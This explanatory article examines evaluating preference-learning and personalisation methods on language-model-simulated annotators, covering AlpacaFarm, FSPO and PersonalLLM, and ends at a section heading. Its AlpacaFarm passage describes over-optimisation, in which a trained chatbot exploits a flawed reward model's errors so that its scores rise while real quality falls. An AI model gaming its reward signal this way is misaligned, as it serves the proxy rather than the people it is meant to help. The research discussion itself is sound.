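# Testing preference-learning methods on annotators simulated by language models: the problem of circularity

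## What a simulated annotator is and what it is used to test

A simulated annotator is a model that judges text in place of a person. It is nearly always a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher writes a short profile of a person (age, job, habits, values), instructs the model to act as that person, and has it choose which of two answers to the same question the person would prefer. Researchers call the profile a persona, and putting it into the model's instructions persona prompting.

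Researchers use simulated annotators mostly to develop and test preference-learning methods, which train or steer an AI system using judgments of which response is better. They rely heavily on simulated annotators when a method has to suit people who want different things. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRISM-X* that published research typically evaluates such methods on users simulated by language models rather than on the people the methods are for.

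### Learning from choices

Preference-learning methods learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one an annotator chose. People often cannot explain what makes an answer good, but they can usually choose between two. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard training technique of the same name (RLHF) to this kind of hard-to-specify problem.

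To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical tool that also ranks sports teams from their match results. It gives every response a hidden score, and the chance that an annotator picks one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

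Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the chance that the annotator picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and equal scores give 50%.

A reward model is a language model altered to output one such score instead of text. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores A one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly, and add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's starting behavior.

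Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of a frozen copy of the original model.

### One preference for everybody

The formula does not account for who is choosing. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call this the assumption of preference uniformity. They prove that when training pools several people's judgments of the same pair, the best-fitting reward model gives each response a probability equal to the share of annotators who chose it.

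If 70% of annotators always prefer the longer of two summaries and 30% always prefer the shorter, the pooled model estimates that any given annotator will prefer the longer one with probability 0.7. That estimate is off by 0.3 for the majority, whose true probability is 1, and by 0.7 for the minority, whose true probability is 0. If the majority grows to 90%, the errors become 0.1 and 0.9. A chatbot trained on these scores favours the higher-scoring option, so it writes long summaries for everybody instead of writing short ones three times in ten. Li and colleagues grant that uniformity may be reasonable for matters such as factual accuracy and safety, where people mostly want the same thing. It is harder to justify for style, where preferences differ more.

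A personalised method uses a record of who made each choice. Li and colleagues' version, P-DPO, gives each annotator an identifier and learns an embedding (a block of numbers) for it. This embedding goes in front of the prompt and shifts the response towards that person's taste. Someone new gets a generic embedding learned from all the annotators.

Li and colleagues first tested their method on a 70/30 split in preferences. They took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their choices with a rule, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Empty summaries satisfy the rule perfectly because nothing is shorter, and they had worked out beforehand that an ideal method would produce them. But a real person who likes brevity still wants a summary. The simulated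 annotator here was a one-line rule rather than a language model, which makes it easy to see how a method can satisfy its simulated users completely and still produce something that nobody would want.

Pluralistic methods have the wider aim of respecting the range of values in a population. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) criticise current practice for training towards a single "representative" user. Some alternatives learn several reward models, while others look for one chatbot that serves no group much worse than the rest.

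These approaches all treat disagreement between annotators as a difference in values, whereas standard training treats it as noise to average away. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that treating it as a difference in values can also be a mistake, because people answer questions on which they hold no opinion and make up preferences on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Recorded human choices are therefore an imperfect standard, and a simulated annotator's mismatch with one is not always an error in the simulation.

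### Keeping score

The usual measure of success is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a grader prefers one method's response to a rival's. If a tie counts as half a win for each method, a win rate of 50% means the two did equally well. But Li and colleagues counted a tie as a full win for both, so two methods that each won 40 of 100 comparisons and tied on the other 20 would both have a win rate of 60%.

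The result also depends on whether one counts test items or people. On 76 test items from 20 people, one version of P-DPO won or tied 49 comparisons with pooled DPO (64%). When each person was counted once, by which method won more often for them, the figure was 12 of 20 (60%). Both samples are small. The grader was an LLM judge, a language model that compares the outputs of the methods under test. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its instructions included each person's demographics, self-description, stated preferences and earlier feedback.

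To find out whether a judge or a simulated annotator can stand in for people, researchers measure agreement. Raw agreement flatters, because two annotators who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give a medical example in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. Two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart tracings into normal and abnormal, and they agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the tracings abnormal and the other 45%, so they would agree by chance on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or about 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. For preference pairs shown in random order, chance agreement is usually close to 50%, so a simulated annotator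 that matches a person on 75% of pairs has a kappa of about 0.5.

Even trained human annotators agree only moderately about personalised responses, according to *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026). In the same paper, reward models trained to predict human ratings reached a rank correlation of about 0.3 with those ratings (1 would be the same order, 0 no relation), about the same as the stronger LLM judges. The paper concludes that ideally the user who receives a personalised response should judge its quality, which is sensible but expensive.

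### Four jobs for a language model

In a benchmark for personalised methods, a language model can do up to four jobs: write the personas, write the candidate responses, label which response each persona prefers, and grade the trained methods at the end. In an invented example, the persona is Maureen and the prompt is "Should my town ban cars from its centre?"

The researcher begins with a line of census-style data describing, for example, a 61-year-old woman in Ohio who is a retired bus driver. A language model then adds personal details, such as a bad knee, a love of crime novels, a dislike of lectures and a firm belief that people should run their own affairs.

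Next a model, perhaps the same one, writes two answers to the prompt. Response A covers air quality, trade and traffic in four balanced paragraphs. Response B is shorter and starts with how people who cannot walk far would reach the shops.

The model labels the responses with Maureen's profile in its instructions. It reads both and picks B. This adds a preference pair to the benchmark, which records the prompt, the choice of B over A, and Maureen as the annotator. Many such pairs, from her and from other personas, make up the training data.

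A personalised method trains on those pairs and writes a fresh answer for Maureen, two blunt sentences about parking for disabled drivers. A rival method, trained on everyone's pairs together, writes a list of pros and cons. An LLM judge, again with Maureen's profile in its instructions, compares the two and picks the blunt one. This counts as another win for the personalised method, although no human has expressed a preference at any stage.

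Actual benchmarks divide these jobs differently. In Castricato and colleagues' test bed, GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, was used in all four. Li and colleagues ran one test on six invented users, each defined by a single preference, such as for concise answers. A small open model wrote the responses, and GPT-4 did both the labelling and the grading from the same descriptions of these preferences. P-DPO won about 90% of comparisons with non-personalised models. Their second test used PRISM, a dataset of choices by 1,500 real people. Language models again wrote the responses and did the grading, but the profiles and preference labels came from the people themselves. P-DPO's win rates against pooled DPO were between 62% and 66%. The whole drop can't be attributed to the human labels, because the base model, the prompts and the comparison model also changed. On PRISM, pooled DPO was also given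 each user's description of themselves, which made it harder to beat.

### Why researchers simulate

The most obvious reason to use simulated annotators is that they cost less. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. At those prices, ten thousand comparisons cost upwards of $10,000 from people and under $100 from a model. Kirk and colleagues paid 530 people £12 an hour for sessions that lasted 52 minutes on average, or about £5,500 in wages. A research group can often find that sum once, but it is harder to find the money, and the weeks that recruitment takes, for every variant of a method it wants to try.

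Simulation also makes conditions repeatable. A person who has already discussed a problem with one chatbot does not come fresh to the next, but a simulated user does. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare 20 language models on 806 tasks, from travel planning to health advice. Each simulated user follows a persona card that the assistant never sees. In five of the six subject areas, every persona with a given task continues from the same opening question and first reply, so later differences come from the user. Deng and colleagues also check separately whether the simulated user kept to its card and to the facts of the task. This check does not compare the simulated user with a real person.

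*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which concerns assistants that offer help unasked, gives two more reasons for using simulation: studying people in their daily lives raises privacy problems, and a simulation can cover longer stretches of behaviour.

The reason hardest to get around is that a simulated annotator is always available to judge new outputs, while a real one may not be. Suppose a real woman much like Maureen once chose B over A, and a dataset records her choice. If a new method then writes a response she has never seen, we can't tell directly from her old choice how she would judge it, and she may be impossible to reach. Castricato and colleagues make this point about PRISM, whose ratings come from real people who can't be called back on demand to rate a new model.

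### What a high score might mean

All of this makes simulated annotators convenient, but researchers disagree about what a high score on such a benchmark shows about real people. If the same model labels the training pairs and grades the results, using the same profile of Maureen, a win rate of 90% shows that a method has recovered what that model writes when instructed to be Maureen. None of the four steps provides evidence about whether retired bus drivers with bad knees would choose B.

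Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but a strong bias. Collecting more synthetic data therefore does not help much. Averaging over thousands of judgments reduces noise but not bias, so a larger sample only makes the biased answer look more certain.

Still, a researcher deciding which of two training methods to pursue may not need to know what Maureen's real counterparts would choose. Simulated annotators only need to rank the methods in the same order as people do, even if they often disagree with people about single responses. AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework from 2023, was an early attempt to meet this lower standard.

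## The case that simulated annotators can rank training methods

Simulated annotators can disagree with people about many individual answers and still rank training methods in the same order as people do. This is the best argument for testing on them, and it rests on simple arithmetic.

### Why unreliable judges can give a reliable order

Suppose people prefer method A's answer to method B's in a share p of comparisons, and a simulated annotator reaches the same verdict as people with probability a. If the annotator is equally likely to be wrong whichever method people prefer, A's win rate in simulation is

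w = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(p − 0.5)

With a = 0.65, a method that people prefer 60% of the time wins 53% of the time in simulation. The lead shrinks, but any method that people prefer still leads as long as a is above 0.5. Telling 53% from a tie takes about eleven times as many comparisons as telling 60% from a tie, but simulated comparisons are cheap enough that the larger sample is often still worth the money.

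Researchers who test search engines faced the same question long before chatbots. They rank engines by how relevant the results are, and human assessors often disagree about relevance. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) describes a test in which Ellen Voorhees ranked the same search systems using two independent sets of human labels. The labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, but the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.90 means that about 95% of pairs were in the same order. The paper suggests 0.9 as the minimum acceptable tau when a language model replaces the human assessors. *Judging the Judges* (2025), which collected relevance labels from many language-model set-ups, also found that kappa varied a good deal between set-ups,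 while most values of tau stayed above 0.85.

This argument depends on the simulated annotator's errors not favouring one method over another. Suppose people prefer method B to method A by 52 to 48, but the simulated annotator is biased towards bullet points, which A uses and B does not. A bias of a few points is enough to rank A first, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

In a similar case from robotics, *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) argues that "simulators need not be a perfect replica of reality to be useful". It proposes judging a simulator by whether a method that beats another in simulation also beats it on a real robot. Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy and ran nine navigation models in both. The correlation between virtual and real success rates was 0.18, which is close to useless. The models had learned to take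 shortcuts by sliding along virtual walls after a collision, whereas a real robot stops when it hits something. When Kadian and colleagues tuned a few of the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. Because they chose the settings for that correlation, the higher figure shows how well a simulator can be made to fit reality, and an untuned one may do much worse.

### AlpacaFarm's test

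In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) apply the same standard to preference-learning methods. They count their simulator as a success if the ranking of methods with simulated annotators correlates well with the ranking with human annotators.

Dubois and colleagues built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from OpenAI models. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on an older model, Davinci003, with prompts that differed in format and examples. Two of the GPT-4 annotators had instructions to favour long or short answers, but none had a persona. For the training data, they also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand of these training labels cost about $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers.

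Dubois and colleagues started every method from the same small language model, LLaMA 7B, already trained to imitate 10,000 example answers. They used each method to train one model on simulated verdicts and another on human verdicts. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated verdicts, and crowdworkers judged those trained on human verdicts. Each model's score was its win rate against Davinci003 on 805 instructions.

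| Model | How it learns | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforcement learning against a reward model | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | Writes 1,024 answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | Imitates answers picked by best-of-n | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT 52k | Imitates 52,000 example answers, without preferences | 39.2% | 40.7% |
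| SFT 10k | The starting model, without preferences | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | Imitates the chosen answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Spearman's correlation compares ranks instead of scores. It equals 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the simulated and human results. Only the two SFT models swap ranks, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The paper's headline figure of 0.98 includes four more models that Dubois and colleagues did not train: GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and the raw LLaMA. For those four, the simulated and human results differ only in who graded the outputs. GPT-4 and the raw LLaMA are also easy to rank, at the top and the bottom.

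Only 6 of the 720 possible orders of six models would match the human order this closely, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But the two SFT models were not trained on preferences, and the same two models appear in both columns. Only the other four methods test whether training in simulation predicts training on people. Those four came out in the same order both times, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

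Crowdworkers did not evaluate every method. DPO tied with PPO in simulation, at 46.8%, but was not tested with people. Dubois and colleagues also left out Quark and binary reward conditioning because they had done poorly during development. That's a sensible way to save money, but it means the study could not have discovered a method that the simulator underrates.

A rank correlation also does not reflect how far apart the methods are. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore weights each wrongly ordered pair by the real gap between its members, since swapping two nearly equal policies matters little. AlpacaFarm does well by this standard, because the two pairs it misorders were close in the human evaluation. The two SFT models were 3.6 points apart, and ChatGPT and PPO were only 2.2 points apart, with an uncertainty of about 1.7 points on each score.

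The simulated gaps between methods are less reassuring. Simulated annotators put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead of PPO, while people put it slightly behind. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour text from the model they run on, and four of the 13 annotators ran on ChatGPT, which may explain part of the difference. Simulated annotators also rated binary FeedME level with the model it started from, whereas people rated it 6.4 points worse, so a developer who relied on the simulator would have missed that the training made the model worse.

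More recent work found that agreement with human rankings depends heavily on the choice of model. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems, which make 36 pairs. Two judges agreed with the human ordering on 34 pairs, two on 30, and one on 21. Size and price did not predict agreement, since the low-cost Haiku and Flash-Lite followed the human votes more closely than two larger models from Anthropic. A majority vote of all five judges did not beat the best single judges. With nine systems, the ranking statistic alone could not distinguish random errors from systematic ones. The formula depends on that distinction, and AlpacaFarm had only ten systems.

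The top of a ranking is the hardest part to get right, and it is usually what matters most to a researcher choosing a method. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites work by Clarke and Dietz on search engines, in which language-model assessments did not reliably identify the best systems, although studies often report a strong overall correlation.

### Why the simulator needed noise

The flipped labels in AlpacaFarm mattered more than how closely its simulated annotators agreed with people. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%). With one of the prompts, GPT-4 reached 68%.

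But GPT-4 was much more consistent than people. Dubois and colleagues measured variability by how often one verdict differed from the majority of three. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.1 for the single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the pool of 13, and 0.43 for the same pool with flipped labels.

The difference showed up as over-optimisation, which happens when training goes too far in raising the score from a flawed reward model. At first, answers with higher scores are better. Later, the chatbot produces answers that the reward model overrates, and its win rate falls even as the score keeps rising. The win rate rose and then fell in this way after training on human verdicts and on the noisy pool, but it kept climbing with the single GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, with more errors to exploit, whereas a very consistent annotator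 is easy for a reward model to copy.

This changed the ranking as well. With the single GPT-4 prompt, best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, while people preferred PPO. So an annotator can match people on single answers as often as another person does and still rank the methods wrongly. This supports judging simulators by their rankings, but it also means that high agreement with people doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

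The match in over-optimisation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dubois and colleagues adjusted their simulator until the effect appeared. They tried random flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% as the lowest that caused over-optimisation. When they tested the simulator's parts separately, most of the effect came from the flips, and the 13 varied annotators did not produce it without them. The order of the methods is better evidence, because the researchers did not choose the flip rate to match it.

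Robotics gives some independent support to the idea that a simulator should reproduce failures. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five robot-control models in three simulators and on real hardware. The average Spearman correlation with the real ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.70. The best simulator was also the only one that matched the hardware results on which changes hurt performance most. Unfamiliar objects did the most harm, and altered lighting or blur did the least. Three simulators are too few to establish a rule, but the result is consistent with AlpacaFarm's.

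### A good test of methods can train bad models

AlpacaFarm's noisy pool simulated human annotators more faithfully than its single GPT-4 prompt did, but training on the pool produced worse models. In simulation, PPO raised the win rate from the starting model's 36.7% to 46.8%. But crowdworkers gave a PPO model trained on the noisy pool a win rate of 43%, slightly below the starting model's 44%. With human judges, PPO scored 50% when trained on the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% when trained on human verdicts.

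Randomly flipped labels contain no information about what anyone likes. They make the reward model worse, and PPO then exploits the reward model's errors, as it does with human data. GPT-4's more consistent labels are close enough to people's to be useful for training, and they leave fewer errors to exploit. A simulator therefore needs noisy labels to test how a method handles noisy human data, although clean labels are better for training a chatbot to release.

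A high win rate in AlpacaFarm is therefore a reason to collect human verdicts and train with the same method on those, but not a good reason to release the winning model. The best settings can also differ. For PPO, the penalty for moving away from the starting model worked best at 0.002 on simulated verdicts and at 0.02 on human ones. A developer who took both the method and its settings from the simulator might well conclude that the method does not work with human verdicts.

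### Agreement by selection

AlpacaFarm's human annotators were a small, carefully filtered group. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 comparisons, all of them ones on which most of the paper's five student authors had agreed. They kept the 16 people who matched the authors' answers more than 70% of the time, and later dropped one whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time.

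This filter is reasonable for a study of general answer quality, since someone who agrees with the other annotators only half the time may be clicking at random. But it also removes careful readers with unusual preferences. Using GPT-4 to spot outliers also made the human standard depend slightly on a model that was part of the simulator. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their crowdworkers may not reflect broader human preferences.

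AlpacaFarm's simulated disagreement was also the wrong kind for studying diversity. Suppose 75 of 100 people always prefer long answers and 25 always prefer short ones. Their pooled labels look the same as those of 100 people who all prefer long answers but pick the short one by mistake a quarter of the time. A personalised method can help the 25 people in the first group who prefer short answers, but the second group has no differences in preference for it to learn. AlpacaFarm's label flips create the second situation, and most of the remaining variation among its 13 annotators came from which OpenAI model they ran on. The study is good evidence that simulation can rank methods aimed at a consensus, but it did not test a personalised method, and its data would have given one very little to learn.

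### Borrowing from robotics to reach different people

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, used simulated users to train a chatbot to adapt to individual preferences, which AlpacaFarm left out. Their method, few-shot preference optimisation, puts a handful of a user's past choices into the prompt before the chatbot answers. During training, the model reads up to eight choices by one simulated user and learns to favour whichever response that user picked in a further pair. After repeating this with enough simulated users, the model should be able to adapt to a new user from eight choices. Eight choices between two responses can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user.

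The hope that this would work on real strangers comes from a technique in robotics called domain randomisation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a program to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The program then located objects in real camera images to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look like "just another variation". Singh and colleagues treat each user as an environment of this kind, so if the simulated users are varied enough, a real user should be one more variation.

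The technique requires the real world to be something the simulator could have produced. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) writes this condition as P(φ_real) > 0, where φ stands for everything that varies between environments, such as friction or lighting, and P is the distribution from which the simulator draws. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar assumption and proves that a robot trained this way can come close to the best possible performance in reality without any real training data. The proof relies on the robot having memory, so that it can use its early experience to work out which of the simulated environments it is in and act accordingly. When the environments are finite in number and differ clearly enough, the loss compared with ideal behaviour grows only with the cube of the logarithm of the time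 spent. The eight past choices in FSPO serve the same purpose as the robot's early experience.

For a robot, the condition is fairly easy to meet. Engineers know that friction matters, can measure it roughly, and can randomise it over a generous range. Chen and colleagues note that the simulator is usually calibrated against the real system first. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways people's tastes vary, and Singh and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated users against real ones. Only a test on people can show whether the real users fall inside the range.

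### How FSPO's users were made

Roleplay, the largest of FSPO's three test beds, has 1,500 personas built from combinations of age, gender and location. Its questions are ones people ask an assistant every day, such as what to cook or where to travel.

One obstacle was that language models tend to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Singh and colleagues addressed this with view conditioning, in which they asked a model to list different points of view on a question and then write one answer from each. For someone who wants to learn to cook, one answer might suggest online videos and another a cooking class. On a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between answers fell from 0.94 to 0.78, and to 0.71 when several models wrote the answers.

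The personas were also too vague. A profile that does not mention food gives no reason to prefer a vegan cake recipe to a steakhouse, so the labels were inconsistent. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o label each pair if the profile allowed it. If it did not, GPT-4o was to choose at random and add a line to the profile that would justify the same choice next time. They measured the effect by entropy, which is 0 when a persona always makes the same choice on a pair and 0.69 nats when it makes each choice half the time. This procedure reduced entropy from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly equivalent to going from a 66–34 split on a pair to a 97–3 split.

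Singh and colleagues reasonably argue that random choices guard against stereotypes, because any combination of tastes can arise. But real people's tastes are correlated in ways that independent random choices do not reproduce, and real people are far less consistent than 97 to 3. Dubois and colleagues had added noise to make their simulator behave like human data, while Singh and colleagues removed it. The two choices make sense for different purposes. FSPO was meant to produce a model that would please people directly, and AlpacaFarm had already shown that clean labels are better for that. But the same evidence makes clean labels a doubtful basis for predicting how rival methods would rank on human data.

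Singh and colleagues also controlled how much the simulated users differed, regenerating the data if users disagreed too much across prompts. They did this because a method can only apply what it learns from one user to another if the two have something in common. This is good engineering, but it means that the amount of disagreement in the benchmark reflects what the method could learn from, and nobody checked it against the amount found among people.

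### What FSPO's human study compared

In simulation, GPT-4o judged the answers with each persona's description in its instructions. FSPO won 82.6% of comparisons with the base model, an off-the-shelf Llama with three billion parameters. RAT, a variant that first writes a description of the user from their past choices, won 90.3%, almost as many as the "oracle", a base model that had the true persona in its prompt.

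Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, evenly split by gender and continent. Each person's choices on nine questions served as the examples for FSPO. The participants then compared FSPO's answers with a rival's on 11 new questions. As controls, Singh and colleagues matched the answers for length and number of viewpoints, and formatted them all as plain paragraphs. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the base model and 72.3% of those with a model fine-tuned to imitate varied answers from the same dataset.

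| Method | Simulated win rate over the base model | Did people compare it with FSPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (base model given the persona) | 90.9% | No |
| FSPO with a written user description (RAT) | 90.3% | No |
| FSPO | 82.6% | – |
| IPO, trained on everyone's pooled choices | 72.4% | No |
| VPL, which learns a range of reward functions | 67.3% | No |
| Past choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% | No |
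| Past choices in the prompt, trained by imitation | 62.8% | No |
| Rewards-in-Context | 53.3% | No |
| Base model | 50.0% | Yes, FSPO won 68.2% |
| Fine-tuned model (SFT) | Not reported | Yes, FSPO won 72.3% |

Random disagreement between people and the simulated judge could explain the smaller lead among people. By the formula for noisy judges, 82.6% would shrink to 68.2% if the two agreed on 78% of comparisons and differed at random on the rest. Training on simulated users still produced a model that real users preferred, which is more than training on AlpacaFarm's noisy pool achieved.

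Participants never saw answers from the methods in the middle of the table, which are the other personalised methods and IPO, a close relative of DPO trained here on pooled preferences. The study therefore can't show that simulation ranked these methods correctly. The comparison with IPO matters most for personalisation, because IPO learns from the same kind of data without adapting to anyone. In simulation, IPO beat every personalised method except FSPO, and its lead over the base model was about two-thirds of FSPO's. So a good part of what the 50 participants liked about FSPO's answers may have been the general benefit of preference training. An easy way to find out would have been to show some participants answers that FSPO had written for somebody else.

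Singh and colleagues made the only comparison between FSPO and pooled IPO on human data. They used PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices, to test how often each method could predict which of two recorded responses a person had preferred. FSPO was right 82.8% of the time and IPO 61.7%. The order is the same as in simulation, which counts in favour of the ranking argument. But a method that predicts choices between existing responses well may still write answers that people don't like. In their human study, Singh and colleagues also kept to everyday recommendations and deliberately left out questions about values, where people disagree most deeply.

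A direct check on the ranking of personalised methods requires testing the same methods with both human and simulated users. Kirk and colleagues did this with matched users, and Gröner and Chiou (2026) did it on a small scale in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, a chatbot summarised articles, and a user edited each summary to suit an audience such as children or busy managers. Two methods tried to learn from the edits. One put the five latest edits into the prompt, and the other kept a written list of the user's preferences. A third version did not learn from the edits.

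With GPT-4o playing the user, both learning methods beat the third version after a single round and then stopped improving. With 30 people, only the method with the written list improved over the session. Putting past edits into the prompt brought no significant gain, so the human data did not support a method that had worked in simulation. Gröner and Chiou are rightly cautious about this. The groups had between 8 and 13 people, and everyone in the group with the written list seemed to be just cutting sentences, perhaps out of fatigue. A tired person who deletes half a paragraph leaves a shorter text and less to learn from than GPT-4o does. For the children's audience, people's edited summaries averaged 88 tokens (words or pieces of words), and GPT-4o's averaged 157.

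## The case that a test bed need not resemble real people

A simulated user that never gets tired is flawed if it is meant to imitate people. But some researchers want a benchmark with users who disagree, a hard task, and a known right answer for each user, and a benchmark can have all three without its users resembling real people.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *PersonalLLM*, on this view and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They call human evaluation the gold standard but think it is impractical to repeat at every stage of a method's development.

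### Users made of reward models

Zollo and colleagues collected 37,919 open-ended prompts from existing datasets, dropped the very long ones and drew 10,402 of the rest at random. Eight strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answered each prompt. Eight good answers leave more room for differences in taste than older preference datasets do, because those often pair a good answer with a poor one and nearly everybody picks the good one.

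Ten published reward models then scored every answer. A simulated user is simply a set of ten weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. User i's score for response y to prompt x is

Rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁·RM₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂·RM₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ₁₀·RM₁₀(x, y)

No language model simulates the user here, and the user has no personal details such as age, job or health. In an invented example with three reward models and three answers to "How do I take up running?", user 1 has weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the reward models, and user 2 has weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

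| Answer | RM₁ | RM₂ | RM₃ | User 1's score | User 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a twelve-week plan | 8 | 3 | 4 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| B: a short pep talk | 3 | 8 | 5 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| C: a bit of both | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

User 1 prefers the plan, and user 2 prefers the pep talk. If a new method produces a fourth answer, the reward models can score it too.

Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing a whole into random shares, whose concentration parameter, α, controls how even the shares are. The sum of a user's ten squared weights measures how concentrated they are. It is 1 if one reward model has all the weight and 0.1 if all ten share it equally. Its average is (α + 1) / (10α + 1), which gives 0.99 for α = 0.001, 0.70 for α = 0.05, 0.55 for α = 0.1 and 0.18 for α = 1. As α increases, the users therefore go from each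 copying a single reward model to all wanting roughly the same blend.

Zollo and colleagues used α = 0.05 and noted that at 0.01 the users already cluster tightly around the ten reward models. Later researchers have gone lower. *PAFO* (2026) simulates 100 users at α = 0.001, which in effect gives ten kinds of user with about ten near-copies of each. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call α = 0.1 "near uniform", though even then one or two reward models usually dominate a user's taste.

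### How varied the users are

Zollo and colleagues compared 1,000 of these weighted users with 500 personas from a public collection. They used a reward model to score the answers as each persona would. A majority of the personas shared a favourite answer on nearly 90% of prompts, compared with only about half of prompts for the weighted users. Among the weighted users, at least five of the eight answers were someone's favourite on about 60% of prompts, compared with about 30% for the personas.

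The comparison is uneven, though, because the personas all ran on a single reward model, while the weighted users drew on that model and nine others. We would expect ten models to disagree more than one. There were also twice as many weighted users, which gave more chances for an unusual favourite. Reward models are trained to score answers rather than to play characters, so a good chatbot might have played the personas with more variety, although simulated survey respondents are also known to be too alike.

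Zollo and colleagues also tested their simulated users on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from real Americans. The score is 1 minus the distance between the simulated and human answer distributions. The weighted users scored 0.839 against the US population, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. They also came closest for 59 of 60 demographic groups.

But simulated users can score high on this measure just by giving varied answers. Suppose people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four ordered answers, and simulated users choose at random with equal probability. With the distance scaled so that its maximum is 1, the random users score 0.83. For white respondents, ada, an early and very small OpenAI model, scored 0.817 and the weighted users scored 0.832. The result is at least consistent with users whose opinions are varied but not particularly human.

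### The ImageNet argument

Zollo and colleagues do not need their simulated users to be human-like, and they explicitly do not claim "a high-fidelity depiction of human behavior". They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that drove progress in computer vision. They argue that although nobody needs a program that tells 120 breeds of dog apart, the task was hard enough that methods which did better on it also did better on useful tasks.

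This is a good argument for hard benchmarks, but ImageNet sets an artificial task on photographs of real dogs, whereas PersonalLLM's preferences are artificial too. Researchers also tried the methods on other tasks, which is how they learned that progress on ImageNet carried over.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, also support the use of synthetic benchmarks, citing Balog and Zhai for the point that a simulation can be useful without being perfect. But Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, require a simulator to be valid, meaning that its behaviour matches that of real users. "Without validity, the insights gained from simulation cannot be trusted," they write. That is true of insights about users, but insights that are only about algorithms can come from users who are openly made up.

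### Planting the answer

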